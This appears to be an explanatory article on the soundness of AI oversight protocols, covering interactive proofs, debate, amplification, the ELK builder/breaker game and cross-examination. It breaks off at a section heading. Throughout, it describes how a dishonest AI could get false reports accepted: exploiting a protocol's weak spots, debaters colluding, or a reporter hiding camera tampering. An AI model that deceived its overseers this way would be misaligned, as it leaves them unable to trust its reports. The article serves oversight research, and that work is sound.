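# Worst-case soundness of evaluation and oversight protocols for AI systems

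## What does it mean for an oversight protocol to be sound?

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a weaker overseer, usually a human, decides whether to accept what a stronger AI system reports. The protocol is sound if a dishonest system, whatever strategy it uses, has only a small probability of making the overseer accept a false report. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Since 1985, "soundness" has had an exact meaning in that field, for conversations between a powerful, untrusted party and a weak party that must decide whether to believe it. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly, borrowed the word and the mathematics.

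People can do some tasks themselves and demonstrate them to a machine. There are other tasks they cannot do but can still judge, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. For a third kind of task, a person cannot even judge the finished work, because it is too long or its flaws are too subtle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a language model that learns to write legal contracts. Training requires labelling each contract good or bad. A contract is good only if every passage is right, and only human judgement can settle whether a passage is right. A lawyer could read each contract in full, but paying for that every time would make training too expensive.

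The lawyer has quicker options. She can read a few pages at random, ask the model to explain itself, or set a second model to look for mistakes. Each of these protocols will catch some bad contracts, but a protocol is sound only if a system built to get a bad contract past her, with full knowledge of her procedure, could not do so. Suppose the contract runs to 200 pages, one page hides a ruinous clause, and she reads ten pages at random. She will miss the clause 95% of the time. A dishonest drafter can therefore beat her procedure nearly every time with a single bad clause, even if the procedure has an excellent record on contracts with mistakes on every page.

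### Interactive proofs

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) widens the notion of a proof. An ordinary proof is a text, "written down in a book", that anyone can check line by line. The paper also covers proofs like those explained in class, where listeners interrupt with questions and the lecturer has to answer. László Babai independently developed a closely related model, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power, questions Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, and Merlin can see all of Arthur's coin tosses.

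An interactive proof has two parties. The prover wants to get a claim accepted and may have any amount of computing power. The verifier decides, and has only polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The verifier may also toss coins. Both see the claim, they exchange messages for a number of rounds, and the verifier accepts or rejects. Write x for the claim, L for the set of true claims, P for a prover and V for the verifier. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* states the two requirements like this:

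Completeness: x ∈ L ⇒ ∃P: Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 2/3

Soundness: x ∉ L ⇒ ∀P: Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≤ 1/3

If the claim is true, at least one prover (the honest one) convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability greater than 1/3. The exact fractions hardly matter, as explained below. Chen and colleagues use a version in which the honest prover always succeeds and a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most δ. The soundness error is the largest probability with which any dishonest strategy gets a false claim accepted.

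The probability in both lines is over the verifier's coin tosses, not over claims or the provers likely to appear. The guarantee therefore holds for each false claim separately, however rare or difficult, which makes it a worst-case guarantee. An average-case guarantee would cover most claims drawn from some stated distribution, but it could miss a contract with one hidden clause. A protocol can also combine the two kinds. Chen and colleagues describe self-proving models, which are trained to supply an interactive proof with each answer. Soundness there holds against every prover, while completeness holds only on average over questions. It seems sensible to relax completeness rather than soundness, since a failure of completeness means the overseer loses a true answer, while a failure of soundness means it accepts a false one.

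Protocols allow some error because interaction would otherwise add nothing to an ordinary text proof. If the verifier uses no randomness, the prover can predict every question, write out the entire conversation in advance, and hand it over as a text proof. *Interactive proofs* shows that interaction also adds nothing when the soundness error must be zero. A verifier that accepts a small risk of error can check far more, up to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

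### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Soundness limits the first error and completeness the second. Either limit is trivial to meet alone, because a verifier can meet the first by rejecting every claim, or the second by accepting every claim. Knowing that a protocol is sound is therefore not very informative until we also know what an honest system can get it to accept, and what resources that requires.

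A rejection also doesn't show that a claim is false. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of their paper, points out that the definition is asymmetric, because when a claim is false, the verifier only has to remain unconvinced and nobody has to prove the claim false. An overseer who wants reliable evidence that a claim is false needs a second protocol, for the opposite claim.

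The soundness error also differs from the chance that an accepted claim is false. Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is true, that honest provers always succeed, and that dishonest ones succeed one time in 100. Out of 1,000 claims, the verifier accepts the true one and about ten false ones, so roughly nine in ten accepted claims are false. With a soundness error of one in a million, that share falls to about one in a thousand. How small the error has to be depends on how often the system lies, which an overseer usually does not know.

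### An example in full

A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which have a line between them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the numbering of the points. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can send a renumbering that turns one into the other. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for every pair. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that an interactive proof does exist. The prover claims that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, and one round goes as follows.

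1. The verifier tosses a fair coin in secret to pick i = 1 or i = 2.
2. The verifier renumbers the points of Gᵢ at random and sends the resulting graph H to the prover.
3. The prover replies with a number j, its answer to the question which graph H came from.
4. The verifier passes the round if j = i and rejects the claim otherwise.

Take the case where the claim is true. Let G₁ be four points in a row, each joined to the next, and let G₂ be one point joined to three others. Renumbering leaves the shape alone, and only G₂ has a point with three lines. The honest prover looks for such a point in H and answers correctly every time, so completeness is perfect. (With four points the verifier could see the difference unaided. The protocol is of use for graphs so large that only the prover can tell.)

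Now let the claim be false, so that G₁ and G₂ are the same graph under two numberings. A random renumbering of G₁ then has exactly the same distribution as a random renumbering of G₂. Whatever H the prover receives, it was as likely to come from one as from the other:

Pr[i = 1 | H] = Pr[i = 2 | H] = 1/2

The reply j can depend only on H and on whatever else the prover knows, and none of that carries any information about i. Every rule for choosing j is therefore right with probability exactly 1/2. The argument makes no mention of how clever the prover is, how long it computes or what it is after. It does need the coin to stay secret, since a prover that saw the coin would pass every round. (Secrecy turns out to be a feature of this protocol and no general necessity: Goldwasser and Sipser later showed how to convert any such proof into one with open coins.)

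A cheating prover has an even chance of surviving one round, so the verifier repeats the round with a fresh coin each time and rejects at the first wrong answer. The prover cannot predict the next coin from past rounds, so the chance of surviving k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. *Interactive proofs* gives an everyday example in which Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur tests her 50 times, each time pouring the two into unmarked cups in random order. If she cannot tell them apart, the probability that she gets all 50 right is below one in 10¹⁵.

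The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 hardly matter because repeating a protocol reduces its error quite generally. If the honest prover sometimes fails too, the verifier takes a majority vote over many runs. The runs can also take place in parallel. Chen and colleagues report that σ parallel copies of a suitable protocol reduce the error to 2⁻σ and multiply the communication and computation by about σ, without adding rounds.

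Repetition has limits that matter for human overseers. It is practical only when a single run already catches a cheat reasonably often. If the lawyer who reads ten random pages of 200 repeats her check 20 times, she reads as many pages as the contract holds but still misses the hidden clause with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36 per cent. Repetition also reduces only the error that comes from the random choice of pages. If she misunderstands a certain kind of clause, she will misunderstand it in every round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in classical theory executes every check exactly, whereas a person may misjudge even a check that the protocol prescribes.

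### Every strategy, or the strategies someone tried

The "∀P" in the soundness condition means that it must hold for every prover, so a protocol can pass many tests and still be unsound. Suppose the verifier's coin in the graph protocol is faulty and alternates 1, 2, 1, 2. An auditor who does not know this tests the protocol on a thousand dishonest provers that guess at random. The chance that any of them survives 20 rounds is about one in a thousand, so the auditor almost certainly sees no failure. But a prover that answers 1, 2, 1, 2 passes every time, so the soundness error is 1, the maximum, even though the auditor's results are accurate for the provers tested.

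Training can produce the alternating answer without anyone designing it. Training adjusts an AI system toward whatever earns a good score. If the overseer's acceptance is part of that score, training amounts to a search for strategies the overseer accepts, and this search can find the protocol's weak spots. The fact that past systems did not exploit a gap is therefore weak evidence about a system that has had the time and incentive to find it.

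Goldwasser and colleagues observed that under their definition the verifier must trust its own coins, but need not trust the prover or even know the prover's program. This is the approach's main attraction for AI oversight, because nobody can yet determine from a large neural network what it will do in every possible conversation. The faulty coin shows that the guarantee still depends on the verifier's randomness. When the coin alternates, the theorem about the graph protocol remains true, but it does not apply to the protocol the auditor is running.

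### Statistical and computational soundness

In the original definition, "every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power. Soundness against all of them is called statistical soundness. Computational soundness is weaker because the bound holds only for provers that run in feasible time, which in the theory means polynomial time. Cryptographers call a protocol that is only computationally sound an "argument" and reserve "proof" for one that is statistically sound.

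A protocol can be much more efficient if it only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of a long list of answers, and sends the verifier only the fingerprint. The verifier then picks a few positions at random, the prover reveals those entries, and the verifier checks them against the fingerprint. There are more possible lists than fingerprints, so some lists must share a fingerprint. A prover with unlimited time could find such lists and choose between them after seeing which positions the verifier picked. The protocol's soundness depends on the conjecture that no feasible program can do this.

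Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that it is safe to rely on such conjectures when the adversary is an advanced AI system. They cite recent results by AI systems, still under review, that if correct would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. A further result, which assumes they are correct, would give a faster attack on the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Even if these results do not survive review, a guarantee that depends on what the prover cannot compute gets weaker as provers get stronger, whereas statistical soundness does not.

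Giving the prover unlimited computing power makes a soundness guarantee stronger but a completeness guarantee weaker. Completeness could then hold even if the only prover able to convince the verifier had to compute for a billion years. An overseer needs an honest prover that somebody can actually build and run.

### The human judge as an oracle

The graph protocol never needs anybody's opinion. The contract case does, and human judgement has no known definition as a program. Theorists deal with this by treating the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and that nobody can look into. In the simplest form the oracle O returns one bit, yes or no. The claim "this contract is good" then becomes a claim about a procedure C that may put questions to O:

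C^O(x) = 1

Here x is the contract, and C might ask O whether each passage is right and output 1 if all the answers are yes. The lawyer could carry out C herself by making one judgement per passage. A useful protocol lets her reach a verdict with far fewer questions to the oracle, so researchers count oracle queries separately from computing time.

In this model, a "true" claim is one that the judge would endorse after completing the entire procedure. Soundness protects the lawyer against a false account of what she would have concluded with unlimited patience. If that conclusion would have been wrong, a sound protocol reproduces the mistake.

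Different works model the judge differently. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H that labels statements true or false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses an oracle that answers yes with a probability that depends on the question, and draws a new independent answer even when a question is repeated. Such an oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings. Independence is doubtful for human judges, since a lawyer who has just called a clause harmless is likely to say so again. Proofs that work for any oracle are said to relativise, and many classical results about interactive proofs do not relativise.

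### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

With an oracle, Holland and colleagues can define an oversight protocol in general. Some number of provers and one verifier exchange messages on a fixed schedule, and any of them may query the oracle. The verifier then outputs a one-bit decision. The graph protocol has one prover and no oracle. A party's strategy is a rule that sets the probability of each possible next message at each point, given what that party has seen so far.

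Debate, as Irving and colleagues propose it, has two AI systems as provers. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of dispute that the systems pursued, not every consideration for and against each destination. After training, users can take an answer without holding the debate.

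Amplification, a proposal from 2018, begins with a question that is too hard for the human to answer alone. The human breaks it into easier subquestions, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the replies. For the contract, one copy might check whether two clauses conflict while another checks a definition against its later uses. A new assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly. It replaces the old assistant, and the human uses it to work on harder questions.

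Recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, builds on a common training method. People rate an AI system's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training steers the system toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. When the outputs become too hard for people to rate unaided, they get help from assistants trained earlier in the same way, which might summarise a contract or look up the law behind a clause. The assisted ratings are used to train a new reward model, which is then used to train a stronger system. That system can then help people rate its successor's outputs.

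## What may a proof assume about the adversary, the honest party and the judge?

A soundness proof covers only the dishonest strategies its rules allow. Cryptographers usually describe those rules as a game. A designer publishes a protocol, including the verifier's instructions. A challenger reads it, then picks a false claim and a strategy for the prover. The challenger wins if the verifier accepts the claim with a probability above the promised soundness error. The protocol is sound if the challenger cannot win.

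The designer must fix the verifier before the challenger chooses a strategy. Otherwise, the designer could write a verifier that rejects whatever that strategy produces but is useless against any other. The designer must also specify how much the challenger can compute, know and remember, who picks the question, and whether several AI systems may work together.

| Freedom given to the challenger | What it strengthens | What it costs the designer |
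|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | The guarantee survives unexpected gains in the system's ability | Cryptographic shortcuts, such as short fingerprints of long lists, no longer count as safe |
| Full knowledge of the protocol | Nothing breaks if the system learns the rules during training | The verifier can keep only its coin tosses secret |
| Memory between questions | The guarantee covers a system that learns from earlier checks | The verifier cannot reuse its random choices or count on unrehearsed answers |
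| Choice of the question | The guarantee covers rare and deliberately chosen questions | Proofs that only bound the average error drop out |
| Coordination with other systems | The guarantee covers debaters who collude against the judge | The verifier cannot rely on one system to expose another |

The limit on computing power can differ between honest and dishonest provers. In what Chen and colleagues call a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question, yet soundness holds against dishonest provers with unlimited time. An overseer then gets statistical soundness and an honest prover that is practical to build.

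Memory is easy to overlook because the usual definitions concern a single question. A deployed system answers thousands, and it might learn which pages of a contract the lawyer tends to skip. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that draw on past debates and concluded that this does not change optimal play, because each debate is zero-sum and a debater can do no better than treat each one separately. The argument assumes optimal players, and it doesn't carry over to a single prover facing a judge with habits. An overseer can limit memory by rewinding the prover, which means restoring it to an earlier state and asking it something else.

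### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plays a related game in which the challenger chooses how training turns out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the players the builder and the breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest AI system, and the breaker looks for a case in which that training would produce a dishonest one.

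Their example is a vault in which an AI controller guards a diamond. The controller looks for actions after which, according to a trained predictor, the camera will show the diamond in its place. Some of those actions stop thieves. Others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not forecast the picture. The builder therefore wants to train a further component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out. One round goes like this:

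1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer, in the hope that it will stay honest in harder ones.
2. The breaker specifies a test case. The predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (variables linked by probabilities), but they use different variables.
3. The builder describes the reporter it hopes to get, which translates the predictor's variables into the people's variables and answers from those.
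4. The breaker describes another reporter that training could produce, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.
5. The builder may object that the case is implausible, or that training would find the honest reporter after all.

The breaker wins this round. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score and the training data cannot favour the honest one. If the controller later finds a kind of tampering that people cannot see, the second reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

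Christiano and colleagues say the method "is not allowed to fail" in any case that is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, however unlikely a real predictor is to work this way. The breaker must argue that the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong, so an honest mistake does not count as a counterexample.

Their main reason for such a strict standard is that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps without warning and without leaving time to invent another. They also expect the strict standard to make research easier in one respect, since researchers can test an idea against a simple imagined case in an afternoon instead of waiting for experiments.

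Critics object that the method rejects proposals that would work in practice. The breaker shows only that training could produce the bad reporter, not that it would, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would find the bad reporter or the honest one. Experiments might show that it nearly always finds the honest one, but by then the builder may have moved on to complicated schemes for avoiding a danger that never arises. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* offers a compromise, in which the builder may argue for a probabilistic conclusion but must state the assumptions that make a given counterexample improbable. This seems fair, because a single plausible story can refute the claim that a method works however training turns out, but it cannot show that the method is worse than the alternatives.

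A proposal that survives the game has not been proved sound, either. To win one of the $5,000 to $50,000 prizes in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal had to handle every counterexample described so far. Those counterexamples covered only the failures people had thought of, whereas a proof of soundness must cover every permitted strategy.

The vault example also shows a limit of soundness. Christiano and colleagues argue that debate and amplification would not solve this problem even if they worked as intended. Training might give the predictor knowledge that people, even with AI assistants, could not acquire with comparable resources. A sound protocol would then reproduce those people's mistake about the diamond.

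### Which side commits first

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each put down a coin without seeing the other's. Anna wins if both show the same side and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna plays heads, tails beats her; if she plays tails, heads does. So each of her choices has a winning reply, but no single choice of Ben's wins against both. With A for Anna's choice and B for Ben's:

∀A ∃B: B beats A (true)

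∃B ∀A: B beats A (false)

Ben can toss his coin and win half the time whatever Anna does, but he cannot guarantee himself more than that.

Let A be a dishonest debater's strategy and B its honest opponent's. Under the first line, every dishonest strategy loses to some honest strategy, but which one may depend on the dishonest strategy. Under the second, the overseer would have a single honest strategy that defeats every dishonest one.

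A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. If honesty is dominant in a debate, a debater has no reason to be dishonest, even if it knows nothing about its opponent. An overseer would also want the honest strategy to win, since a dominant strategy can still lose.

A Stackelberg equilibrium describes a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing a reply. Write s for the leader's strategy, t(s) for the follower's reply to it, and u_L and u_F for their payoffs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define an approximate version with a tolerance α. The pair s\* and t is an equilibrium if

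u_F(s, t(s)) ≥ u_F(s, t′) − α for every s and every reply t′

u_L(s\*, t(s\*)) ≥ u_L(s, t(s)) − α for every s

The leader moves first, and the follower always replies about as well as it can. The leader expects this and chooses about as well as it can. Going second can be an advantage. If Anna has to show her coin first, Ben wins every time. A guarantee that an honest debater wins as follower is therefore weaker than a guarantee that it wins as leader.

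In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Under stated conditions on the argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness in the strong order: one honest prover earns a positive expected reward against every estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. They prove soundness in the weak order: for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low using only moderately more computation than the prover. The proof constructs this estimator by running the prover's strategy against itself many times, which is possible only once that strategy is fixed. An overseer therefore cannot prepare one estimator in advance and trust it against every future prover. If further training changes the prover, the estimator has to adapt again.

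The order in which debaters commit to their strategies does not matter if they have unlimited computing power, because in a finite game where the players take turns, see every move and cannot draw, one side has a strategy that wins against all replies. Irving and colleagues remark in a footnote that limiting the players' capacity can make such a game behave like one with hidden moves, where the order does matter.

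The soundness bound in prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, not for each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this bound and further assumptions about the questions to show that in every approximate equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a parameter set in advance. With ε = 0.01, the prover could still be wrong on almost one question in twenty, and the theorem does not identify which ones. That may be acceptable in training, where a system can still learn a good deal from a reward that is right 95% of the time. It is much less acceptable if a dishonest system, or someone using it, can steer the conversation toward questions on which the protocol fails.

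### Why one debater should tell the truth

Proving that an honest debater could win doesn't ensure that either debater is honest. In the game Irving and colleagues propose, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The reward is zero-sum, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Zero-sum reward alone does not make debaters truthful. If a false answer persuades the judge and the opponent cannot refute it, the opponent's best move may be to give the same answer or tell an even more persuasive lie. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, a debater who lies tends to lose because the opponent can usually refute the lie. The researchers hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they say that whether the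 claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Even if every equilibrium is honest, training only gets close to one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which debaters learn to be honest, get out of practice at answering lies, and are then beaten by the next dishonest variant that training produces. They hope that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

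Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems with proper incentives and equal computing ability, one of which is truthful. They find the last condition especially worrying. This objection slightly overstates what the theorems require, because neither debater needs to have an honest character. The theorems show that an honest strategy wins within the model, but training still has to find that strategy. If neither debater has learned it, or if the two have learned to collude, the judge can still accept a lie even though a winning honest strategy exists.

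Chen and colleagues propose removing the second debater. If a single-prover protocol is sound, the verifier rejects false claims even when no honest system is present, and the overseer loses only the true answers an honest system would have given. Such protocols are hard to find for questions that depend on human judgement, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that none can cover every computation that consults an oracle.

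### Polynomials and human judges

The class of problems with single-prover interactive proofs (IP) equals the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory (PSPACE), so a single prover seems at first to be enough. Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE, building on a protocol by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The central trick, called arithmetisation, turns a logical statement into a polynomial.

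Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and 0 if not, and define y the same way for the second. Under a written rule, the client is protected if the contract includes at least one of them. The prover claims that exactly three of the four possible versions protect the client.

1. The parties translate logic into arithmetic. "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The rule turns into p(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy. It matches the written rule wherever x and y are 0 or 1, but it also has a value at every other number. They do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only remainders after division by 101. These 101 numbers form a finite field, a finite set in which the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing hold.
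2. The prover sends a summary with one variable, f(z) = p(z, 0) + p(z, 1), which works out as z + 1. The verifier checks that f(0) + f(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The prover must now defend the claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) equals f(5), which is 6.
4. The prover sends g(z) = p(5, z) = 5 − 4z. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 1 = 6 and picks another random number, say 7.
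5. The verifier computes p(5, 7) unaided and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, or 78 modulo 101. This equals g(7), so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed that all four versions protect the client. It would then need a false summary with f(0) + f(1) = 4, such as 2z + 1. The graphs of the true and false summaries are different straight lines, which meet in at most one point, so with probability at least 100/101 the random number leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The same holds in the second round, and in the last step the verifier catches any false claim that remains. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101, about 2%, and a larger field lowers this bound. The verifier could have checked all four versions of a contract with two clauses directly, but 50 clauses give more than 10¹⁵ versions, and the protocol takes only 50 rounds.

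Without the written rule, only the lawyer can say whether a version protects the client. The protocol still works until the last step, where the verifier needs the lawyer's judgement at x = 5, y = 7. She can assess a contract with or without a clause, but there is no contract in which the first clause has the value 5. Some polynomial agrees with her on all the real versions, but to find its value at such a point, the verifier would generally need her verdict on every version, which is infeasible with 50 clauses. The prover could state the value, but the verifier would have no practical way to check it.

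The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativise, meaning it does not work for every oracle. No other proof can either, because if the oracle's answers are random, then with probability one there are problems that a computer with polynomial memory and access to the oracle can solve, but that have no single-prover protocol with the same access. Debate avoids this problem because its judge only assesses ordinary statements, which is why researchers accept the added complication of a second debater.

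Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, as saying that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. This rule of thumb guards against theorems that require questions no human judge could answer, but it may also exclude some useful theorems.

When a program can check the work, as with a formal mathematical proof, the task needs no human verdict and the verifier can use arithmetisation freely. The self-proving models described earlier are an example, since their developers train them on computations that already have interactive proofs.

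Human judgement is also unlikely to resemble a random oracle. A lawyer who accepts a clause will usually accept it with one word changed, whereas a random oracle's answers to similar questions are unrelated. A protocol could exploit such regularities. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for oracles described by a low-degree polynomial, in which the verifier consults the oracle once, at a random point of the field. A standard construction extends a database to such a polynomial. To apply this to a human judge, someone would have to show that such a polynomial exists and find a way to obtain its values at points that correspond to no real question. Their other approach allows an arbitrary oracle but requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its output doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers do.

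Another option is to replace the judge with a learned model. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a reward model judge most debates to save human time. Because such a model is a program made of arithmetic operations, a prover could in principle use non-relativising techniques to prove what it outputs. But the proof would only establish the model's verdict, so wherever the model mispredicts the lawyer, a dishonest prover could get a false claim accepted with a valid proof.

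## What can debate prove when the debaters have unlimited computing power?

If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues based their theoretical case for debate on this result, which is much older than their proposal. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976.

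PSPACE limits memory but not time. A program can reuse its memory, so a small memory can support a very long computation. A 100-bit counter, for example, can run through 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues list some problems in PSPACE: working out perfect play in Go with a turn limit, counting the primes below a very large number, and running a physical simulation for exponentially many steps, as long as each moment has a short description. Most theorists believe that a polynomial-time judge could not solve all such problems alone, but nobody has proved it.

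### Moves and quantifiers

Let H again be the procedure that stands in for the judge, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Without help, the judge can only compute H(q) for a question q. If one AI system may supply evidence x, the judge can confirm any claim of the form "there is an x with H(q, x) = 1". This covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. An opponent who may reply with y extends the reach again:

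∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice, who argues for "yes", wins if she can make a statement x that defeats every reply Bob could make. This condition has two quantifiers, "there is a statement" and "for every reply", and each further move adds another. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

A small formula shows how the game works. Each variable is 0 or 1, Alice claims that the formula is true, and Bob claims that it is false:

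∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

1. The formula begins with "there is", so Alice chooses x. She picks 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever Bob does.
2. The next quantifier is "for all", so Bob chooses y. He picks 0.
3. Alice chooses z. She needs it to differ from y, so she picks 1.
4. The judge puts in the values and finds that (1 or 0) and (0 ≠ 1) both hold. Alice wins.

Bob would have lost with y = 1 too, since Alice would have answered z = 0. But if Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob could have picked y = 0 and won, so the defender of a true claim wins only by playing well.

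Now swap the last two quantifiers, so that Alice has to choose z before she sees y. Bob copies her z and wins every time, and the new formula is indeed false. The same thing happens with any formula, because denying a string of quantifiers turns each "there is" into "for all" and the reverse:

not (∃x ∀y ∃z: H = 1) is equivalent to ∀x ∃y ∀z: H = 0

The left-hand formula without the "not" describes a winning strategy for Alice when the claim is true, and the right-hand side describes one for Bob when it is false. The protocol is therefore complete and sound with zero error, and the judge uses no randomness. The judge examines only one of the eight ways to fill in the variables. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and the judge still checks only one, which takes reading 100 bits.

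Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE in this setting, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins. It tries every possible debate in turn, keeping only the current one and a short record of what it has learned at each move. The search could take impractically long, but PSPACE limits only memory.

### Halving a long computation

The other half of the theorem requires a way to turn any computation with limited memory into such a game. The usual method is to keep cutting the computation in half, which Irving and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers.

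Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She has to say how many lie in each half, and the two counts have to add up to seven. She says four from 0 to 7, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the upper half again. She now claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob picks 14 to 15, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15, and she loses because the judge notes that 15 = 3 × 5.

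However Alice splits her false total between the two halves of the list, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal each time, until one number is left. This takes four halvings for 16 numbers and only 100 for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The judge just has to add, subtract and check the last number.

For a general computation, Alice states what the memory contains halfway through. If she has lied about the result, either the first half does not lead to the memory contents she stated, or the second half does not lead from them to her result. Bob picks a faulty half, and they repeat the process on that half until a single step remains. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 halvings.

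This argument relativises because the judge needs to understand only the final step. If that step is a question to the lawyer about a clause, the judge can ask her the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version with an oracle for human judgement, in which the judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however long the computation is.

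The computation must be deterministic. If every step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events herself. She can make each step plausible and still reach a result that would almost never occur, and Bob will find no single step to dispute. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Fixing all the random numbers as part of the question would make the simulation deterministic, but they doubted that real AI systems could learn to debate a simulation fixed in this way.

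### Cross-examination

Halving also requires Alice to write down the entire memory at each midpoint. That is manageable for a count of primes, but a computation that tracks thousands of related clauses might have a memory too large for the judge to read.

With cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the 200-page contract, Alice would record a verdict on every page. If one page hides a ruinous clause, Bob gives the page number, and the lawyer is certain to catch the clause by reading that page alone. If the contract is sound, Bob's objection fails whichever page he chooses.

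It helps the judge if the debater who disputes an argument must name its earliest error. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The judge can then treat everything before the lemma as agreed, and the debater cannot switch to another objection if this one fails.

Alice must not be able to change her record after Bob has chosen a step. If the record is too long to write out in advance, each debater can question independent copies of the other that cannot communicate. Suppose a contract uses "the supplier" for a parent company in one clause and for its subsidiary in another, and Alice's argument works only if she can switch between the two meanings. Bob can ask a copy of Alice what the term means without revealing which clause he will attack. Whatever the copy answers, he can attack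 the clause that needs the other meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an overseer can create such a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context.

Questioning copies of the debaters extends what debate can prove with unlimited computing power beyond PSPACE, to a class called NEXP. NEXP consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

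### How little the judge can read

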